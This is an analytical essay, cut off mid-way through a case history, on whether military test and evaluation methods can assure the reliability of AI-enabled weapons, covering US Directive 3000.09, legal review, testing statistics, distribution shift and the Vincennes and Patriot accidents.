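# Can military test and evaluation methods assure the reliability of AI-enabled weapons?

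## What testing must show before an AI-enabled weapon is fielded

Test and evaluation means running a system under chosen conditions and judging from the results whether it meets its requirements and works in use. Armed forces test weapons this way before fielding them to learn whether they will work in combat and whether they will strike things they shouldn't. The practice developed for machines that engineers designed part by part. When a fuze failed on the test range, engineers could take it apart, find the cause and change the design.

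Weapons now also contain learned models, which are software whose behaviour engineers fit to training data instead of writing it out as rules. A drone may use one to recognise a vehicle in its camera image during the last seconds of flight. The Pentagon's Maven system uses them to pick out objects in surveillance imagery for analysts and commanders. Both are AI-enabled weapons, a term that covers any weapon, or system that selects targets for weapons, in which a learned model performs a function that affects the use of force. Some are also autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets, once activated, without further action by an operator, but in many others a person still picks each target.

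No line of code in such a model defines what a tank looks like, so engineers can learn little about what the weapon will do by reading its design. Most of the evidence has to come from running it, which makes testing more important than it was for older weapons.

### Testing terms, and a seeker that always works

Developmental testing takes place during design. Developers, or testers working for them, look for faults and check that the weapon meets its specifications. For example, they might feed stored images to a missile seeker, then hang it under an aircraft and fly it over parked vehicles. In operational testing, which comes later, ordinary military users operate the weapon under realistic conditions, such as at night with an opposing team hiding its vehicles under nets. In the United States, the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational testing independently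 of the weapon programmes.

Verification checks that engineers built a system to its specification, and validation checks that the system does what its users need. A seeker may pass verification by recognising a given tank in 95% of the images its specification calls for, but fail validation because it is of little use against an enemy who has welded cages over his tanks' turrets. The goal of both checks is assurance, which is justified confidence, based on testing and other evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in a stated use.

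Reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure, for a stated time or number of uses, under stated conditions. A seeker that powers up, finds a vehicle and guides the missile into it on every one of 200 firings is perfectly reliable as a piece of machinery, but it may sometimes lock onto the wrong kind of vehicle, which is a matter of accuracy. Suppose it accepts 95% of the tanks it scans and wrongly accepts 2% of everything else. In an armoured column of 40 tanks and 10 trucks, it will accept an average of 38 tanks and 0.2 trucks, so about one lock in 190 is wrong. On a road with 2 tanks and 400 civilian vehicles, the same seeker will accept about 2 tanks and 8 civilian vehicles, so about four locks in five are wrong.

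Safety depends on the consequences of those mistakes, which range from a wasted missile if the seeker locks onto a burnt-out hull to dead passengers if it locks onto a bus. Lawfulness depends separately on whether a commander may use the weapon in a particular place. A lawyer could approve the seeker for use against the column but forbid it on the road. An accuracy figure therefore means little without an operating envelope, which states the places, targets, conditions and times for which the weapon is approved.

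Whether the wrong lock also counts against reliability depends on how the "intended function" is defined. It does not count if the function is "hit a vehicle", but it does if the function is "hit a tank", and then the 100% figure no longer holds. Much of the argument over standards for AI-enabled weapons is about who defines the intended function.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the original in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved the current text on 25 January 2023. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes cyber weapons, mines,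 unguided munitions, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system.

Verification, validation, and developmental and operational testing, together with training and doctrine, must meet the central standard of "sufficient confidence" in three things. First, the weapon must function as anticipated in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts and uses countermeasures. Second, it must complete engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must break off or seek further input from the operator. Third, it must be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

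An ordinary reliability requirement names a success rate and a level of statistical confidence, for instance 95% success shown with 80% confidence. Directive 3000.09 gives neither number. Its definition of failure includes human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield, so the seeker's wrong lock would count. But it defines minimising failure as reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements (force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack) "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The directive adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never engaging anything.

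It is reasonable for the directive not to set one failure rate for all weapons, because a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea and a drone that hunts vehicles near a town should not have to meet the same one. The directive does tie the standard of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. But someone must then set a figure for each weapon, and the directive does not require that person to write it down. It mentions "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" in a list of research and development priorities that the under secretary for research and engineering oversees, so in 2023 the thresholds were still to be worked out.

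Section 3 sets testing duties that apply whichever acquisition route a programme takes. Testers must analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour, run repeated cyber tests, and verify that any AI is "robust according to design requirements". They must also confirm that the autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". If the system changes after initial operational testing, it must go through appropriate testing again to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded, with automated tools such as simulation used wherever feasible. If a change creates a new operating state (a new value of the variables that describe the system's status), testers must characterise how the weapon behaves in it. If a change alters how the weapon can move between states, the whole system may need a new operational test. The service that owns the weapon must also monitor it for changes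 in design or surroundings that require more testing.

These definitions suit a system with a list of modes, such as searching, tracking and engaging, better than they suit a learned model. Retraining can change which objects the model classifies as tanks without changing any of its modes or transitions, so a tester who looked only for new operating states would miss the change.

On top of the testing, certain autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to non-targets and that plans exist to test reliability under realistic conditions. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering in this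 review. The officials then verify that testing has *demonstrated* that the system can be reprogrammed fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, but only that testing *assesses* performance and reliability, consistent with the potential consequences of a mistake. The wording on performance and reliability does not explicitly require a good result, though read with the "sufficient confidence" policy it presumably implies one.

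Many weapons do not need the senior reviews. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected; operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles against objects rather than people; and weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects. All of them must still undergo the Section 3 testing. A modified version of an approved weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside the earlier approval.

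In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary may waive the senior reviews, in which three officials must approve the weapon before development and again before fielding. The testing duties and the legal review stay in force. Officials outside the programme also still judge the tests. The under secretary for research and engineering evaluates developmental testing, and the operational test office evaluates the weapons under its oversight. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, calls the waiver a significant loophole. It is narrower than that may suggest, but it removes the senior approvals when urgency will tempt programme officials to cut testing short.

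It is hard to judge how the reviews work in practice because no public case shows how much confidence officials consider sufficient. In a remark quoted by Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through a review. A later analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, found no evidence that this had changed. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the department declined to comment when a reporter asked about particular weapons in September 2023.

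Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to take part in every decision to fire. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The requirement is still misunderstood. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from the news outlet NOTUS, a defence official says that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the think tank CSIS, had already corrected the same mistake about the 2012 version. If an operator approved every target, testers could count on that operator to catch some of the seeker's errors. But the directive permits weapons whose targets no operator approves, and for those weapons the assurance has to come from the tests alone.

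In *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, examined the department's Responsible AI guidance, which Directive 3000.09 incorporates by reference. GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects, some of them weapons and some analytical tools. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidance, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample was small, at ten projects out of several hundred, and some were at an early stage. Still, Section 3 requires monitoring after fielding, which will be expensive to add if a programme has not planned for it by the time it writes requirements.

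### The rewrite

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the directive updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. In late July, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still treated the update as pending. As of early December 2026, the January 2023 version was still the latest public one. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so part of any new policy may never be made public.

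The memorandum calls for AI adoption without "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and also for rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It gave the Secretary of War (the defense secretary's secondary title since September 2025) and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard test methods for AI in national security. Under the 2023 directive, testers verify that AI is robust according to its design requirements. The memorandum defines robustness more broadly, as maintaining performance under a variety of circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". If the new directive adopts that wording and programmes take it seriously, testers will have to deliberately test weapons outside their intended operating conditions, which is more work than the 2023 directive requires.

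Others expect the change to go the opposite way. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the department would contain the risks of any revision that speeds up fielding or compresses testing. The department is meanwhile setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command on short deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress may also legislate. A Senate panel has approved rules on autonomous weapons (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*), and the legal research group LawAI lists autonomous weapons policy among the subjects in drafts of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027. A statute would bind the Pentagon more firmly than its own directive, which the department can reissue or waive.

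### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires a legal review of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" that a party studies, develops, acquires or adopts. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances." More than 170 states are parties, but only a minority have disclosed a standing review procedure, and none has to publish its findings. The United States never ratified the Protocol and reviews weapons under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 calls for a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed one before fielding.

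A lawyer reviewing a rifle or a bomb has fairly settled questions to answer: whether a specific treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes superfluous injury, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military objective or it is indiscriminate by nature. A technical description and some firing data are usually enough to answer them. For the seeker, the review depends on the last question, which has to be answered from test results. Ordinary test programmes may not supply those results. A test built around mission effectiveness counts tanks hit, and it may include no ambulances, tractors or crews climbing out to surrender. Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argued in 2017 that reviewers should be involved early, at the main decision points of a procurement. A lawyer can then still ask for these cases to be added to the tests.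 By the end of the procurement, the lawyer can only reject the weapon or approve it with restrictions.

The law of war gives no figure for how many wrong locks are too many. Some lawyers would compare the weapon with a competent soldier doing the same job, or with the weapon it replaces. The comparison with a soldier is attractive but hard to apply, because nobody has good error rates for soldiers, and because soldiers make different mistakes while every copy of a model has the same blind spot. Other lawyers put most of the burden on the commander, who must take precautions in each attack anyway. In their view, the reviewer has to identify some circumstances in which the weapon is lawful and record the limits. This is closer to how ordinary weapons are reviewed, but it assumes the commander will know how the error rate changes between settings, which only testing in each setting could show.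 In practice, whoever drafts the weapon's requirements probably sets the threshold, and the lawyer takes it as given.

Lawyers also disagree about whether software that recommends targets needs a legal review. The narrow view is that it doesn't, because the software destroys nothing and a person decides, which makes it closer to a map or a radar than to a weapon. The broader view is that it does, because Article 36 covers "means or method of warfare" as well as weapons, and software that largely determines who gets attacked appears to be one or the other. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* takes a similar position on policy grounds, urging the Pentagon to treat the whole AI-enabled chain, from fusing sensor data to choosing what to strike, as a weapon system in its own right. The classification also affects testing. Directive 3000.09 treats cueing and prioritising targets as semi-autonomous functions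 subject to Section 3 when a weapon system performs them, but the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems. A stand-alone targeting program might therefore escape both the legal review and the directive's testing duties, even though its errors lead to the same wrong strikes as errors in a weapon's seeker. For that reason, the broader view seems better.

Retraining raises the question of when a weapon needs a new legal review. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which favours new treaty limits on autonomous weapons, advised in its 2006 guide to legal reviews that a modified weapon needs a new one. That advice suited hardware that changed every few years, but a drone's recognition model may get new training data every few weeks, and US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that reprogramming be quick. A full review each time would delay updates, including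 those that fix dangerous errors. But reviewing only changes of mission or target would miss a model that had improved on average but got worse at telling a tractor from a missile launcher. A workable compromise is for the reviewer to approve an operating envelope and a fixed set of tests, including legally sensitive cases, that every retrained version must pass. Failing the tests or leaving the envelope would reopen the review. The directive comes close to this by requiring new senior approval for "substantially" different algorithms, but it does not settle whether the same network with new weights is a different algorithm.

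### Britain, NATO and the 2023 declaration

Article 36 is the only one of these commitments that binds states under international law, and it binds only the Protocol's parties, which include Britain. Britain's Ministry of Defence also published internal rules in November 2024 as JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. They are mandatory inside the ministry, as Directive 3000.09 is inside the Pentagon, but they are not legislation. JSP 936 covers AI across defence, including office software, while the American directive covers only weapons. The Pentagon divides testing duties among several offices and has three senior officials review a limited class of weapons. JSP 936 instead requires each defence organisation to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for its AI projects' compliance. The teams that buy and run a system produce the evidence. An identifiable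 person is therefore accountable for the seeker even if it would have been exempt from senior review under the American directive, but that person works for the organisation that wants the weapon, which is the weakness of this arrangement.

NATO members agreed to six principles of responsible use in the alliance's 2021 AI strategy: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Under the reliability principle, AI applications should have well-defined uses and be tested and assured for those uses throughout their life. The wording closely follows the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI. The NATO principles are political commitments, and each member decides for itself what they require of a given weapon.

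More than fifty states, but not China or Russia, have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. The declaration is not legally binding. Its endorsers agree that military AI should undergo "appropriate and rigorous testing" within its intended uses and across its life cycle. For systems that keep learning after fielding, they agree that states should also make sure, for example through monitoring, that critical safety features have not degraded.

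## Whether test results can predict how a learned model behaves in combat

All of these policies assume that testing can show how a weapon will behave in use. The Department of Defense's operational test office issued the most detailed American guidance on such testing, *DoD Manual 5000.101*, in December 2024. It covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

Many safety engineers doubt that test results can predict how a learned model will behave in combat. They argue that testing alone cannot show that failures are very rare, that trials cannot reproduce what an enemy will do, that testers have little basis for reasoning about untried cases when a model is opaque, and that retraining weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Testers have a reply to each point, though some replies are much better than others.

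### The method in DoDM 5000.101

The manual divides data into four sets. Developers fit the model to the training set, and nobody may use that set to judge operational performance, because a model can do well on images it was trained on by fitting their quirks. The validation set comes from the same population of data as the training set, and developers use it to check progress and adjust settings such as the number of layers in the network. After training, developers and testers both run the model on a shared test set so that they measure the same thing. The independent test set shares no items with the other three, and testers withhold it from the developers.

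For the tank seeker, the first three sets might all come from one summer of flights over a single training area. The independent set would need to include tanks in snow, tanks under nets and some corrupted images, because the manual requires it to be operationally representative and to contain both familiar and new kinds of input. Testers withhold this set because developers who know what is in it tend to tune the model to it, even unintentionally. But a withheld set can still be unrepresentative, since a new enemy vehicle that nobody has pictures of will be missing from it too.

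Testers may first examine the model alone, measuring its recall (the share of real targets it accepts) and its precision (the share of accepted objects that are real targets). The seeker's recall is 95% everywhere, but its precision falls from over 99% against the armoured column to about 19% on the civilian road. The same model can therefore look excellent or useless depending on the mix of objects in the test set.

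Testers then run the model inside the weapon, where engineers may have compressed it to fit a small processor, and examine what its errors lead to. Finally, they test the weapon with its users to see whether operators can predict what it will do, including when it leaves its expected envelope, and whether they notice odd behaviour in time to stop it. The manual sets no general pass mark for these tests and leaves the figures to each programme's requirements.

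It also leaves out two kinds of AI until test procedures for them mature: reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and generative AI. No public revision appears to have added them. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), published two months later, also postpones fuller treatment of both and describes generative AI testing as "still in its infancy". The guidebook lists automated defensive weapons and electronic warfare among the uses of reinforcement learning. Such weapons may still be built, and Directive 3000.09 still requires programmes to test them, but testers have no agreed procedure.

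In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposes banning generative AI from weapon control until researchers can model and predict hallucinations, which are outputs that sound plausible but are false. At a panel reported on by the defence association AFCEA, she objected especially to using generative AI in safety-critical systems that no branch of government can evaluate. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), also rates generative AI as highly unsuitable for weapons, but for AI-enabled weapons in general it recommends rigorous testing and governance over outright bans. Cummings's condition is sensible for weapon control because, if nobody knows what triggers hallucinations, a low count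 in one set of tests is weak evidence of what the next set will show.

### How many trials a low failure rate takes

If trials are independent and each fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough trials without a failure that a weapon failing at rate *p* would pass them all only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

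| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Chance of at least one failure in 400 encounters at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 33% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 4% |

The last column shows why the low rates matter. On a road with 400 civilian vehicles, a seeker that wrongly accepts one in 1,000 still has a one-in-three chance of accepting at least one of them. A single failure during testing raises the number of trials required from 2,995 to about 4,740. The trials must also be independent. Two minutes of video of one lorry may contain 3,000 frames, but those frames are much closer to one trial than to 3,000.

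In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) did this kind of calculation for aircraft software that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testing one copy would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. They also checked whether fixing bugs during testing and extrapolating the improvement would help. For the six programs they examined, finding just the last bug that needed fixing would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

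Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that someone who starts with no knowledge of a program and watches it run for *t* hours without failure should give only even odds that it will run for another *t*. A thousand hours without failure is therefore very weak evidence that the program will run for a million more. In a command-and-control system they analysed, nearly twelve times as much testing raised the average time to failure less than fourfold, because the frequent faults turned up first and the rare ones remained. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the drafters of the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 also recognise that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

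The arithmetic is correct, but it constrains a missile seeker less than an airliner. Few weapons need a failure rate of one in a billion, and Littlewood and Strigini observed that military systems often have lower safety requirements than civil ones, because their sophistication also protects users from the enemy. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that act rarely but that testers can run quickly. A seeker's recognition model nearly fits this exception, since it may choose only one target per flight, but a computer can run it on thousands of stored images a minute. Testers can therefore easily run the model on 29,956 images, although they could not conduct that many live firings.

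Almost two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They now doubted whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the method for judging whether each answer was right. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show.

Another reply is to drop the absolute standard and require only that the weapon do better than whatever it replaces. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends baselines drawn from the proficiency standards that human operators must meet. This can make the number of trials manageable. If crews wrongly fire on one civilian vehicle in 100, then 299 trials without such an error are enough to show with 95% confidence that the weapon does better under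 the same conditions. But the method needs relevant human standards, and error rates for soldiers in combat mostly don't exist. Older automated weapons are awkward baselines too, since doing better than Patriot, an air defence system that has shot down friendly aircraft, would not show that a new weapon was safe.

### Whether the trials resemble combat

A failure rate measured in trials applies in combat only if the trials resemble combat. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to work out a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another. For learned models, this problem is usually called distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained and tested and those in which it is used. Mud, smoke, a new camera, or a country where farmers drive different tractors can cause it.

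Combat performance is even harder to predict because the enemy chooses the conditions. Suppose one paint pattern in 10,000 makes the seeker mistake a tank for a lorry. Random testing would give a failure rate of one in 10,000, but if the enemy discovers the pattern and paints every tank with it, the seeker will fail in every engagement. No number of random trials guards against this, and for weapons it seems a more serious objection than the statistical one. The manual requires testers to try evasion (inputs that deceive the model) and data poisoning (tampering with the data it learns from), but they can only try the attacks they think of.

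Even without an enemy, an autonomous system could face more conditions than testers can cover. In its autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense lists weather, terrain, background clutter, threats and friendly forces among the variables, and estimates that a system could easily encounter billions to trillions of combinations.

The most practical way to make test results more predictive is to limit the conditions in which a weapon may be used. A weapon approved only for use against a few classes of warship, in open sea and away from shipping lanes, will meet far fewer combinations of conditions than one approved for roads. The guidebook recommends a similar approach called task-based certification, in which officials approve a system for a few tasks and add others as evidence accumulates, much as human operators earn their qualifications.

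This does not prove that people will keep to the envelope. The guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb built to hit static targets such as buildings. Crews later learned to use it against moving vehicles, which they could do because they were guiding the bomb themselves. Commanders under pressure will also be tempted to use an autonomous weapon outside its envelope, but there will be no operator to compensate for its mistakes.

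Simulation lets testers run thousands of situations that would be too dangerous or expensive to stage, such as a road with ambulances, refugees and burning vehicles in any arrangement. To give useful results, the simulation has to run the weapon's actual software and feed it realistic sensor data. Realistic data is hard to produce, the Department of Defense explains in its AI guidebook, because a learned model may react to features of an image that people never notice. A simulated tank can look perfect to an engineer and still differ from a real one in a way that changes the model's output. Testers check simulators against live trials, which usually cover only a small part of the conditions of interest. The simulator is therefore least trustworthy in conditions that have not been tested live, which are the ones testers most need it for.

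### Reasoning about cases nobody tested

Testers have never tested every condition, and with older machines they did not need to. They could fly an aircraft at a dozen speeds and use physics to predict how it would behave at others. They also knew from physics where to expect trouble, such as near the speed of sound. In standard test planning, testers therefore pick points across the range of conditions and assume that performance changes smoothly between them.

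Learned models often break that assumption. A tiny change in the input can flip the output, and failures may be scattered through the middle of the envelope rather than concentrated at its edges. The AI guidebook concludes that standard test designs tend to overestimate how predictable such a system is. The autonomy guidebook gives the example of a self-driving vehicle whose vision model has learned to react to a certain shade of red instead of recognising stop signs. The vehicle could pass a test on every stop sign in the country and still brake for a shopfront of the same shade.

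The AI guidebook therefore advises testers to measure worst-case performance separately from the average. They can search for failures by using the result of each test to choose the next one. This finds many more faults than evenly spaced trials do, but testers who find none may have tested the wrong conditions.

A mathematical proof can guarantee a model's behavior across a whole range of inputs at once, and researchers have produced such proofs for small networks. The Department of Defense cites a tool called Neurify that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, which is tiny by current standards. Engineers can prove that slightly brightening an image does not change the model's answer, but even with more computing power they could not prove that the answer "tank" is right, because nobody has a mathematical definition of what a tank looks like.

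A better way to deal with a model's opacity is to set independent limits on what the model can do, which engineers call runtime assurance. A separate, simpler program monitors the weapon and takes over if the weapon breaks a rule, such as a ban on attacks outside a set area or after 20 minutes of flight. Engineers can verify these limits by ordinary methods without understanding the model. Many weapons also have the simple fallback of not firing, although if a ship's missile defence holds fire, the ship may be lost.

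The limits only catch errors that the simpler program can detect. A boundary on the map, for example, would not protect a bus inside it that the model mistook for a target. To catch that mistake, the monitor would have to detect that the model was unsure or that the image was unusual. Testers would then need to establish how reliable the monitor was, and test both the switch between the two programs and the fallback itself.

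Developers can bring this evidence together in an assurance case. They start from a claim, such as "this seeker is acceptably safe in this area", divide it into smaller claims, and attach evidence and any known reasons for doubt to each. This mainly helps reviewers see which assumptions the claim depends on most. For example, the whole case may depend on one simulator that nobody has checked for winter conditions. But an assurance case adds no new evidence, and the autonomy guidebook acknowledges that overall confidence in one is hard to assess. Littlewood and Strigini found that even formally combining a good development record with long failure-free testing improved confidence only modestly.

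### When the model changes

Test results apply only to the version that testers ran, and retraining may have made the next version worse in some respects. Ordinary software has a milder form of this problem. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity. The only way they saw to regain confidence was to run the repaired program for a long time without failure. Strictly, then, testers would have to restart the count of 2,995 failure-free trials after each retraining.

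This is tolerable for the model alone, because testers can automatically rerun the whole set of images overnight. At the panel that AFCEA covered, Jane Pinelis, chief AI engineer in a branch of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, recommended early, frequent and repeatable tests. Repetition does make the test set less independent, since developers learn something about it from each score. The manual suggests enlarging that set over time, which helps if the added material is really new. But no armed force can repeat trials with live weapons and human crews every few weeks.

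The behavior of weapons that keep learning after they are fielded is even harder to predict from tests. In the autonomy guidebook's example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and teaches itself to avoid brown surfaces, which could later keep it off passable ground. Such a system may also gradually forget how to handle rare but important situations. A test result therefore describes the system only as it was when tested. Forbidding weapons from learning in the field and releasing each new version only after testing would be simpler, and seems clearly better for any system that selects targets.

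Monitoring after fielding is supposed to catch what the tests missed. The manual requires test organisations to enable timely detection of data drift, meaning a change in the inputs reaching the model, and to support ways of returning to an earlier version or a safer mode. Drift detection can show that the seeker is receiving images of unfamiliar terrain, but not that the weapon hit the wrong target, such as a school bus. Somebody has to establish that from other evidence, which is often poor behind enemy lines. A one-way drone destroys its camera when it strikes, and jamming may stop it from sending anything back. Monitoring also begins only once the weapon is in use, so people may already have died by the time it reveals a fault.

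Littlewood and Strigini suggested that where the evidence falls short, authorities could openly set a less demanding requirement for a system's early life and defend it as a political decision about acceptable risk, rather than overstate the technical evidence.

### The Red Cross argument for prohibition

Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has urged states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A person who activates an autonomous weapon does not choose the exact target, time or place of the strike, yet the law of war requires people to distinguish civilians from combatants, weigh expected civilian harm and take precautions. The ICRC argues that people can do this only if they can foresee and limit what the weapon will do, and that some weapons, particularly those that rely on machine learning, make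 this impossible.

The starting point is correct, but it also describes homing torpedoes and naval mines, which the law regulates without banning outright. Few governments dispute that the legal duties fall on people, but they disagree about how much foresight those duties require. An artillery officer cannot say where each shell will land, but knows the spread well enough to judge whether a village is too close. If that is lawful, knowing a seeker's error rate in a given setting should be enough in principle, even if nobody can predict what it will lock onto each time. However, the spread of shells is known from physics and long experience, and the enemy can do little to change it, while a coat of paint on a target can change a seeker's error rate. The comparison with artillery therefore supports relying on a seeker's measured error rate only where conditions stay close to those of the tests.

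Learned models also vary too much to all be treated as unpredictable. A model that hunts warships in empty ocean may be easier to predict than an old-fashioned mine in a busy strait. The ICRC's proposal allows for this, since it covers how a weapon is used as well as how it is designed. Its requirement that users be able to explain the weapon's effects is harder to interpret. It could mean explaining why the model chose each target, a standard almost no modern neural network would meet. But if users need only know what kinds of object set the weapon off and where it tends to fail, good test results could provide much of that knowledge.

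The United States has argued that existing law forbids indiscriminate weapons and that a new ban is unnecessary. The ICRC replies that states interpret that law too differently for it to be reliable. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, largely for ethical reasons that better testing would not address. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes human supervision and limits on targets, area, duration and the presence of civilians. Those limits are close to the narrow operating envelope that testers would choose anyway. Neither the ICRC nor the United States has said what error rate would make a weapon predictable enough.

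## What the Patriot, Vincennes and AI targeting cases show about testing

Armed forces have used automated weapons in combat for decades, and a few accidents have left detailed public records. These records often show whether the software, the data, the operators or the procedures failed, and whether a better test before fielding could have found the fault. The two best-documented systems are Aegis, on US warships, and the Patriot air defence system. Engineers wrote the rules for both by hand, so their accidents are evidence about automation in general, such as how crews treat a computer's output, but not about how learned models fail. The record for learned models is much thinner and consists mostly of press reports about Israeli targeting software in Gaza and American targeting software in Iran.

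### Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. Seven minutes later, two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system tracked aircraft by radar, displayed them to the crew and guided the missiles. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony and found that they did not match.

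According to the tapes, the aircraft was climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor and sending a civilian identification code, but the Vincennes crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. The F-14 label came from an operator who queried the aircraft's identity and received a military code. He had set his equipment to the range of the airport, and the setting did not follow the aircraft as it moved, so the code may have come from a military plane on the ground.

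The supposed descent is harder to explain. One crew member kept announcing that the aircraft was losing altitude, although his own console showed it climbing. The captain's large screens could not show altitude in real time, and he was busy with the gunboats, so he relied on his air-warfare officer, who passed the report on without checking his own console. Fogarty's medical advisers thought that men under stress who expected an attack had misread the evidence to fit that expectation. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* instead attributes the error to a reused track number. When the captain asked about the aircraft by its original number, the computer had already reassigned that number to a US Navy jet elsewhere, which was descending.

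Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded that Aegis had "performed as designed". The radar had measured the airliner's height correctly, but Crowe also recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, recounts in *Machine Failing* (2024) that Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator of altitude change in the mid-1970s. Without one, operators had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads or on scratch pads.

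To find this fault, testers would have had to watch a crew that was already fighting gunboats while an airliner climbed towards it from a shared airfield. A test of radar accuracy would not have found the fault. The sea trials were much easier. Ding reports that threats came only from a predictable area, and that crews could tell an attack was coming when other aircraft left the range. Congressional auditors, who did their interviews before the shootdown, also criticised the tests at RCA's land site, where the system could not fire real missiles and differed from the version that went to sea.

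A harder trial would probably have exposed the display problem, but it might not have saved the airliner. Crowe doubted that the altitude report was decisive, because an unidentified aircraft was closing on the ship and ignoring its warnings. But General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal.

### Patriot, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Engineers had based the computer's criteria on anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of those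 Iraq was likely to fire. The criteria were so broad that a jet descending to land could meet them.

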